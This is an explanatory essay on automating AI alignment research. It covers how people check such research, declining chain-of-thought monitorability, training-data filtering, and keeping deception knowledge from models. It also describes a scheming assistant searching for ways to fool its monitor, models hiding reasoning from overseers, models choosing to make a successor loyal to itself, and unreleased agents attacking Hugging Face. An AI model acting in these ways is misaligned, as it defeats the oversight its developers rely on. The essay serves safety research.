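Shared mistakes are common in science, and scientists usually find them eventually. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travels through an invisible medium called the aether. Michelson and Morley's experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity of 1905 led physicists to abandon the idea. Bowkis and colleagues use this history to explain why errors matter more in alignment research. Physicists had decades to correct their mistake, but developers who wrongly conclude that a dangerous AI is safe may deploy it before anyone finds the error.

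The note for UK AISI's alignment team describes a trade-off between direct feedback and safe feedback. For example, giving a new drug to a patient is a direct test, but if the drug is deadly, people find out only after it kills the patient. Testing it on cells in a dish is safe, but the result may not hold for patients.

In some fields there are many steps in between. To train an AI to make money, a developer could let it trade with a virtual account, then with a real one, and finally let it try to raise the value of a whole company by legal means. Each step is riskier and more informative than the one before. Research on making AI more capable has similar feedback, because a bad idea eventually leads to poor results on benchmarks. (A more capable AI may well be dangerous. The note's claim is only that the benchmark isn't.)

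For alignment there may be no middle steps. The direct way to test whether a superintelligence is aligned is to build it, which would be catastrophic if it weren't. The safe alternatives are indirect, and according to the note, some of them are suspect, such as training an AI to produce research that looks good to human judges.

This argument applies only to claims about systems that could do grave harm. People can safely test whether a training method makes a small model more honest, and Anthropic's automated researchers worked on questions of that kind. The disagreement is about how far such results carry over to much stronger systems. If each model is only slightly more capable than the last, tests on the last one should be a fairly good guide to the next. This reassured one reader of the note, since progress so far has been rapid but continuous. But when skills are uneven, one skill can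 jump even if average progress is smooth. A model could score only a little better overall than its predecessor and still be the first that can reliably tell when people are testing it, in which case the tests that worked on its predecessor would stop working.

### Three kinds of research

People can check some alignment research much better than the rest, which supports a more hopeful view. Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* sorts research by how people evaluate it.

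People can judge some work just by whether a measurement improved, such as how well a model predicts text. Such work is common in research on making AI more capable, and alignment research includes some too, as when a team tries to lower the rate at which a model cheats.

Carlsmith's second category is "normal science", which includes biology, physics and mathematics. Checking work in these fields can require judging whether an experiment was well designed and whether the interpretation fits the other data. Scientists have a good record on such judgments because they can run more experiments or check a proof. Carlsmith places much of alignment research in this category. This research has an advantage over biology because researchers can look inside a model, change it and repeat an experiment quickly.

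Conceptual research is research that people can evaluate only by thinking and arguing, because they have no experiments or proofs to check it with. Philosophy and predictions about the distant future are standard examples, and people still disagree about both. In alignment, it includes theories of what an agent is, accounts of how AI might become dangerous, and overall safety plans. The category depends on how people can check an idea, regardless of how the idea arose. Relativity was a great conceptual advance, but it counts as normal science in Carlsmith's sense because physicists could test it.

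Carlsmith proposes automating testable research first and doing a great deal of it to find better ways to check conceptual research. For example, a laboratory could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other specialties can reach those results with the model's help. Researchers could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, find people who overlook them, and test whether hearing two AIs debate the arguments helps those people spot the mistakes. They could also ask a model to forecast events that happened after its training data ends.

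Bowkis and colleagues doubt that existing techniques are adequate. Many of these techniques break a hard question into easier ones for people to answer. Some of the easier questions still require judgment, such as how relevant an experiment on one model is to another. People must also combine the answers. This is straightforward for a deductive argument, where one false step is enough to invalidate the conclusion. It is much harder for a safety assessment, which combines many linked probabilities, and Bowkis and colleagues know of no satisfactory technique for this.

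Carlsmith recognises part of this difficulty. He is cautiously optimistic that developers can build an automated alignment researcher without major conceptual advances that they can't test. But he accepts that showing it to be safe is partly a conceptual project, because somebody has to combine different pieces of evidence. His approach could greatly reduce the amount of work that people can't test, but it would still leave that last step, where one wrong assumption can do the most damage.

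### An assistant that reports nothing missing

A commenter on Carlsmith's essay objected that normal science depends on conceptual insight. The commenter had looked up how long the body takes to reabsorb certain chemical messengers after nerve cells release them, and found two figures, about 1 millisecond and about 10. The commenter thought that one of the measurements relied on an unstated assumption and so was not measuring what the researchers believed. Somebody has to think of that possibility, because repeating the experiments would only confirm both figures.

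Carlsmith replied that his categories concern how people check an idea once they have it. If an AI proposed that one experiment had measured something else, scientists could probably test the proposal.

The commenter answered that people can usually verify an AI's claim that a paper is missing a specific key idea, but if the AI says the paper looks fine, they can't verify that nothing is missing. The commenter had already seen language models approve of an analysis without mentioning that it rested on a confusion.

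Carlsmith thought this was no harder than getting good suggestions from an AI in other fields, as long as the AI isn't deliberately withholding them. Companies will want AI that notices such things in biology or in their own engineering, so they have good reason to solve the problem. The commenter roughly agreed, but wasn't sure that current training methods would solve it.

The objection seems right about omissions, and it is more serious when the assistant knows far more than its reviewers. A reviewer may still think of a problem after a colleague with ordinary knowledge finds none, but most reviewers will be inclined to believe an assistant that has read the whole literature. That assistant could still miss a hidden assumption, because wide reading doesn't imply the judgment to notice one.

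### Leike and Pfau on gradual progress

In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike (2026) returns to the plan of building a human-level AI alignment researcher and leaving superintelligence to it. Leike argues that people will be able to understand its work because it is in their own field. Leike also expects the transition to be gradual, so developers can adapt their safeguards to each new model. Claude already writes almost all of the research code at Anthropic and does most of the reading of model transcripts, and Leike sees the remaining steps as a series of small improvements.

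Leike's main evidence is that alignment has improved while models have become more capable. In Anthropic's automated audits, where one AI tries to provoke another into misbehaving, Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, did much better than the Claude models from May 2025. Leike calls the audits very imperfect and says that alignment is still in "easy mode" because people can read and understand what the models write. He also reports that Anthropic spent much of 2025 on hard tasks without clear criteria but made little progress.

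He doubts that this has to stop automated research. Developers can already measure progress in several areas of alignment. Where they can't, they could let models try many things, pick out the most interesting findings, and have models replicate them many times.

The weak point is the assumption that people can follow the work of a human-level researcher. This holds for an assistant that resembles a human colleague, but is less certain for one whose judgment has just reached human level and whose recall and speed are already far above it. A reviewer might understand every sentence of a report that combines results from 300 papers but not have time to check whether it represents them correctly.

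Jacob Pfau, one of Bowkis's co-authors, raised a different objection in a comment on the essay. He argued that human science is trustworthy because separate groups make different mistakes and criticise one another, not because each scientist has excellent judgment. If one model or a few closely related models do most of the research, the same mistakes will recur and no independent group will be there to notice them. Replication would not help much, since a model that has misunderstood an experiment will misunderstand it every time.

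Pfau added that people can't check the judgment separately from the routine work. An agent that writes code for an experiment also decides what to plot and which patterns to mention. Leike replied that most of these small decisions don't matter much. He agreed that shared errors were a worry, but expected people to keep evaluating the important results for some time, so they could notice such errors and tell the models to avoid them.

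That reply works for errors that people can recognise. Pfau also worried that a model's judgment could become too good to explain. Experienced scientists acquire their research judgment by seeing a lot of research, and they find it hard to put into words. A model that produces many papers' worth of work in a week could acquire much more of this judgment. People would then have to let the model follow instincts they can't check, or hold it back and lose much of the benefit. So checking the model's work is still difficult after its weakest skill reaches human level, and could get harder as its judgment improves.

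### Less of the reasoning is visible

When reviewers can't tell whether a result is right, they can consider how it was produced. Carlsmith compares this to a detective who believes a detailed, consistent alibi partly because an ordinary suspect would struggle to invent one, though a superintelligence could do so easily. Some signs of careful research lose their value in the same way. A thorough list of references suggests that a human author took care, but an assistant can produce one in seconds.

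Developers have used the chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering, as a partial substitute for checking the work itself. It may show, for example, that the model dropped three failed runs because it took them for glitches. This substitute is becoming less reliable. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) used UK AISI's pre-release tests of models to track the properties that let a monitor catch a model doing something undesirable. They found that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than they expected. One reason is that models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

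OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor by reading their written reasoning. Models that are better at predicting text can also solve more problems without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can make a model better at controlling what its written reasoning shows. OpenAI calls its measures of both abilities imperfect.

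Both studies are about catching bad behaviour, and neither tested whether reviewers find fewer honest mistakes when they see less of the reasoning. They probably do, at least when the result alone doesn't show whether the work is right.

### What people can still check

People can check some kinds of work without being as skilled as whoever produced it. For example, a weak chess player can tell who won a game between masters.

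| Research | How people can check it | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs | A computer program verifies each step | Whether the theorem describes the real system |
| Code | Tests, or a second version written separately | Cases that no test covers |
| Experiments on existing models | Another team repeats them with different methods | A mistaken idea of what the experiment measures |
| Short-term forecasts | People wait for the outcome | Whether the skill extends to distant events |
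| Safety plans and choices of research direction | People argue about them | Assumptions that everyone shares |
| Claims about systems too dangerous to build | Indirect evidence from weaker systems | Whether that evidence carries over |

A laboratory can automate the easier checks so that its reviewers have more time for the rest. In the earlier example, suppose automatic tests can check 160 of the 200 weekly reports and catch 90% of the serious errors in them. The five reviewers can then read 25 of the other 40. If errors are spread evenly, the laboratory misses 1.8 a week instead of 9. More than half of the missed errors are in the 40 reports that only people can judge.

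Bowkis and colleagues suggest a way to further reduce how much reviewers must read. One agent would condense a large body of research into a few new studies, chosen so that a second agent could use them to predict the conclusions of all the other research. Reviewers would read only these studies. They would also have fewer findings to combine, and so fewer hidden links between findings to account for. Nobody has yet shown that this works, and the second agent would have to differ enough from the first that it didn't share its assumptions.

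## Can developers choose which skills come first?

Developers have some influence over a model's capability profile, which the argument about uneven skills treats as given. They pick the training data and the tasks the model practises on. They also decide what work to give the finished model and who may use it. People have proposed four main ways to use these choices: give the assistant only small tasks, train its judgment early, keep dangerous knowledge out of its training data, and keep the strongest models inside the company.

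### Settling for a weaker assistant

In 2023 Leike preferred to train the assistant by having people judge each small step of its work, and he was willing to accept a less capable assistant as a result. The most capable one would probably come from end-to-end training, in which a model carries out a whole project and is rewarded for the outcome. OpenAI had just tried a method similar to Leike's in mathematics, and the model learned better when people rated every step of a proof than when it was told only whether the answer was right. Leike told Filan it was very unclear whether step-by-step feedback would keep up with end-to-end training in the long run.

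The performance a developer gives up for safety is often called an alignment tax. A company that sells a chatbot would lose customers to better products if its tax were large, but a research assistant that only its own laboratory uses doesn't have to compete for customers. Leike thought the real alternative to such an assistant was hiring more people, which is slow and expensive. Suppose a laboratory has 100 researchers, and an unrestricted assistant would multiply their output by 50 while a restricted one would multiply it by 10. By choosing the restricted assistant, the laboratory gives up four fifths of the possible output, but it still gets as much done as if it had hired 900 more people.

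A model that is never trained on long projects should also be worse at long-range planning, the skill that decided which threshold came first in the earlier example with close monitoring. It would still have all its recall and coding ability. However, a program that strings thousands of small tasks together could pursue a long-term goal even if no single task involves one. People can at least read that program, unlike a model's weights.

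Filan's objection about automating 99.9% of the work also applies to an assistant restricted to small tasks. If people still have to work out what an aligned AI requires, and that makes up 5% of the work, output can rise at most twentyfold, instead of the thousandfold that 99.9% automation would allow. If the prompt supplies the wider aims, as Leike suggested, the assistant is no longer restricted to a narrow view. The only remaining restriction is that training never rewarded it for how a plan lasting years turned out.

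The weak-supervision experiment at Anthropic suggests that restricting an assistant could greatly reduce its performance, because agents that worked from a list of ideas written in advance did much worse than agents that could change course. Unlike in 2023, a laboratory that holds its assistant back now also gives up a stronger model that it has already built for customers who pay for long tasks. Leike's argument still works if the laboratory forbids its safety team to use that model, but its other teams would probably keep using it to make AI more capable.

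### Training judgment early

Improving the weakest skill faster makes the assistant useful sooner and leaves less time for its other skills to pull ahead. In the earlier example, faster progress in judgment cut the surplus in recall from 64 times human level to 16 times.

Leike divided alignment research into two parts. One is ordinary machine learning work, such as running experiments and reading the results, which he expected AI to become good at anyway. The other is deciding which experiments would make progress on a vague problem. He thought people who wanted alignment to advance faster than capabilities should focus on automating the second part.

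*What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (Africa, 2026) describes the same bottleneck from inside a research team. In three of its five lines of research, the team had not found the right precise questions to ask. For example, somebody has to define "deceptive alignment" well enough to write a test for it and be confident that the test measures the right thing. An AI can suggest 20 definitions, but a person still has to recognise the one that captures the worry. In March 2026 Africa expected AI to make this kind of work perhaps twice as productive and expected no great leap within 18 months.

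Such forecasts are unreliable. Africa also guessed that AI might automate well-defined mathematical work six to twelve months later than machine learning experiments, but within nine months AI had resolved about a third of the most discussed open problems in mathematics. Africa did allow for surprises, including that research judgment might simply come from good reasoning and a lot of search, in which case it could arrive suddenly.

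To train judgment, a developer needs examples of good judgment, and the TASTE benchmark provides a method for collecting them. A commenter on LessWrong objected that the benchmark amounted to a test of general research taste, which Anthropic could then train its models to pass. One of the benchmark's researchers replied that developers will improve judgment anyway wherever results are easy to verify, so safety research needs help with questions whose answers are hard to verify. The researcher also thought that progress on one such test carries over only partly to others, because models would otherwise be much stronger already. However, the researcher conceded that capabilities research has hard-to-verify questions too, and that judgment may carry over better in future.

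If learning to judge safety proposals does little to improve an AI's capabilities research, it may also do little to improve its work on the parts of safety research that its training examples leave out.

Even if the skill carried over completely, the two fields might not gain equally. In an invented example, judgment takes up 40% of the time in safety research and 10% in capability research, where quick trials can replace much of it. An assistant that halves the time spent on judgment makes safety research 25% faster and capability research only 5% faster. If AI has already made everything except judgment ten times as fast, the same assistant speeds up safety research by 77% and capability research by 36%. When the other work takes almost no time, both fields become nearly twice as fast, and safety research no longer gains more. People would also have about half as long to check each advance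 before the next one.

Better judgment probably helps safety research more for a while, but nobody has measured the shares this depends on. Better judgment could also make the assistant more dangerous if long-range planning improves with it.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

A model can't recall information that was never in its training data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by filtering out biological knowledge related to weapons. The filter first selected documents containing at least two terms from a list of warning words, then passed them to a small classifier trained to tell dangerous biology from ordinary biology. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document selected in the first step, which was between 8% and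 10% of all documents.

The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (weights) from scratch. The filtered models scored about as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated subjects, but did no better than chance on one format of the weapons-related test. They also resisted 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of the filtered-out material, over ten times as much as safeguards added after training had withstood.

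Later experiments made the gaps deeper, using medicine as a harmless stand-in. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. With whole-document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Both methods worked better on larger models. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, added a step that trained a model to get worse at medical text, alternating it with normal training. A one-billion-parameter model then needed over 20 times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as one trained with filtering alone.

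All of these models are tiny by current standards, and an experiment at Anthropic had a smaller effect. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports that filtering lowered a model's accuracy on weapons-related questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the model lost 33% of its advantage over chance. An Anthropic employee who works on preventing misuse later said the company didn't adopt the method for chemical and biological weapons because narrow filters had achieved little. Broad ones, the employee said, would probably have removed so much chemistry and biology that the models became much less useful to scientists. A *Deep Ignorance* researcher replied that this explanation left out important details, such as whether Anthropic had replaced the missing documents with harmless ones on nearby subjects. Doing so had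 prevented most of the damage to ordinary biology knowledge in the *Deep Ignorance* project.

The main weakness of filtering a research assistant's training data is that the assistant can still learn from what it reads after training. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models passages containing the answers, the models used them well. An assistant with web access could look up most of what the filter removed, and it might work out the rest. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as open questions whether dangerous abilities can emerge from harmless data and whether filtering can separate skills as closely related as attacking and defending computer systems. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), researchers have not yet established which training content leads to which capabilities.

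Filtering out knowledge could be more useful against a scheming assistant than against people who misuse one. It makes no difference to a terrorist whether an AI remembers a recipe or looks it up, but an assistant that has to search for ways to fool its monitor leaves a record that the monitor can read. The Anthropic employee did not rule out filtering for this purpose.

### Must an alignment researcher know how AIs deceive?

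*The case for removing AI alignment and ML from the training dataset* (2023), a blog post, lists what a model would need to know to deceive its developers: that it is a model in training, how training changes it, how training differs from real use, and what its overseers look for. If they examine its internal workings, it would also need a rough idea of how their methods work. The post proposes removing the main alignment forums and the machine learning research literature from the training data, which its author guesses would catch about 80% of the relevant text. Chen, Tucker and colleagues later suggested a narrower version that removes papers on how AIs could scheme, deceive or sabotage.

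An alignment researcher needs this literature. The post proposes training the model without it, testing whether the model is safe, and only then teaching it alignment research under close monitoring. The exact tests and monitoring methods would stay secret even from a trusted assistant.

Testing the assistant before it learns how people test models has an advantage, because good behaviour is stronger evidence when the model knows little about the tests. But developers also need to know whether the assistant still behaves well after it has read how earlier models fooled their overseers, and by then they are testing a model that understands tests. They can at least compare its behaviour before and after that reading.

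It is also unclear whether developers can keep a model ignorant of deception. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data works for precise facts found in few documents, but not for tendencies such as producing toxic text. If they are right, filtering might keep a model from learning how a particular company's monitor works, but probably not from learning the general idea of deceiving someone in authority, which appears in many novels.

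Another approach is to let the model know about deception but change how it expects an AI to behave. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters, varying only the text about AI in their training data. One model was trained on the usual text, and another on text with nearly all discussion of AI removed. The other two were trained on the usual text plus invented documents, about 1% of the total, about AIs in difficult situations. In one model's documents the AIs behaved badly, and in the other's they behaved well. Each model then chose between a good and a bad action in thousands of scenarios, such as one about whether to make its successor loyal to its developers or to itself. The researchers had based the invented documents on some of these scenarios and held out the rest.

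| Training text | Bad choices, scenarios covered by the documents | Bad choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Usual text | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Usual text plus AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Usual text plus AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. The benefit of good examples lasted through further training to make the models helpful and safe. After that training, the model with good examples chose badly 9% of the time and the ordinary model 34%, when both were prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless. The model trained on text about badly behaved AIs also did better than the ordinary one after the further training, so that text did no lasting harm in this case.

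The results come from small models answering two-option questions, and a model can pick the right option without acting on it. Still, they are encouraging because they suggest that an AI alignment researcher could keep its knowledge of deception. They also suggest that removing the literature, which would sacrifice some of that knowledge, might be the less effective safeguard.

A laboratory could also divide the knowledge. The *Deep Ignorance* researcher who answered Anthropic's explanation proposed two versions of a model, one trained on filtered data for most users and one that also learns the removed material, for registered specialists. Similarly, the copies that write code and run experiments could remain ignorant of deception while a few others design the tests. This would work only if the laboratory controlled communication between the copies, because filtered models can use whatever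 they read. In the July incident, about 1,200 agents shared a message board.

### Keeping the strongest models inside the company

A developer can also leave a model's mix of skills unchanged and limit who uses it. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cites more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They say many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release their strongest unreleased models, and that both companies have struggled to contain or control such models in internal tests. One proposal is to keep future models for internal use and give outsiders only products built on them, for instance in science and mathematics. Some employees would rather stop training new models.

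Keeping a model internal makes it harder for criminals to use and leaves fewer places where it can go wrong. But it does little to reduce the danger from a research assistant, which works inside the company and may have access to the company's code and chips and to the training of its own successor. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The company said its responsibility begins in training and includes its own use of models. The July attack on Hugging Face supports the spokesperson's point, because unreleased models carried it out.

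OpenAI has changed its rules accordingly. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes separate safeguards for research, internal use and release. A model must pass one review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. OpenAI trains its most advanced models without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Two months earlier, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model.

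A research assistant starts work when staff begin using it, so a review before then is well timed. The review is also one of the hard judgments that the assistant's research is supposed to inform. The reviewers work for the company that wants to use the model, and they have to rely on tests that the model may recognise. If companies stop releasing their best models, outsiders will also have fewer chances to find what the reviewers missed, unless the companies give them access, as they did for METR.

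### Narrow systems that never study their developers

Some people would not build an automated alignment researcher at all. According to a commenter on Mowshowitz's 2023 article, MIRI's reasoning is that an AI that is superhuman at a few kinds of engineering, and thinks only about those, is less dangerous than one that thinks about how its developers' minds work. Under this plan, people would use the engineering AI for a specific task that stops the development of more dangerous AI and gives them time to solve alignment themselves.

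AlphaGo Zero shows how uneven an AI's skills can be. It knew nothing except Go, so it could not have formed a plan to deceive anyone. But a Go program can practise its whole task in simulation. An AI that could engineer a way to stop every dangerous project would need much broader knowledge, and perhaps some understanding of the people running those projects.

More modest tasks came up in the same discussion, such as designing an AI that people could fully understand. Another participant suggested that people keep making the decisions and use specialised models to be more productive. In alignment research, one such model might search for proofs that a separate program can check. It could be superhuman at this without having any information about its developers. People would still have to choose the theorems and decide whether they describe real systems.

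Choosing is harder now that general models do the work of specialized ones. Mills gives the example of a mathematician at Anthropic who used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old. A lab that wants only a theorem prover could still build a narrow one, but it would be paying for a separate system to do what its general model already does.

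### What competition and general training allow

The common factor in models' scores suggests that general training improves many skills at once, so a developer can't easily improve only the useful ones. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI reported preliminary evidence that its upcoming model Astra might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's safety framework. GPT-6 Astra also solved 49 of 50 physics problems, and OpenAI had not built separate systems for hacking and physics.

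It is harder to hold a skill back than to bring one forward. Extra practice can help a model develop judgment sooner, adding to what it gains from general training. Filtering the training data becomes less effective as general training improves the model's reasoning, because a model that reasons better can reconstruct more of what it never read. Developers probably have the most control over specific knowledge, such as the details of their own monitoring, and the least over broad skills such as planning.

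Competition has the same effect. Restricting an assistant slows a company down, broad filtering makes its models less useful to scientists, and an unreleased model earns less. Better research judgment is the exception, because it also helps a company build more capable AI. Companies will therefore want it whether or not it makes anyone safer, and they have no commercial reason to develop it for safety research first.

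OpenAI has called for shared rules partly because, it argues, a laboratory that holds back alone can lose ground to its competitors (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026). The company says that its own pause in training and evaluating its strongest models put it at a competitive disadvantage. It wants limits on how far future systems may exceed human abilities, and it wants developers to show at each threshold that their safeguards are adequate. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model, but the proposal doesn't specify the threshold or how to pass the check.

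OpenAI suggests perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as one way to decide when a model has reached a threshold. Like any overall score, perplexity can hide differences between skills. Two models could have the same perplexity even though one is far better at breaking security and the other at choosing research problems. OpenAI would also use other tests, but the rules could favour the safer of the two models only if those tests measured the skills separately.
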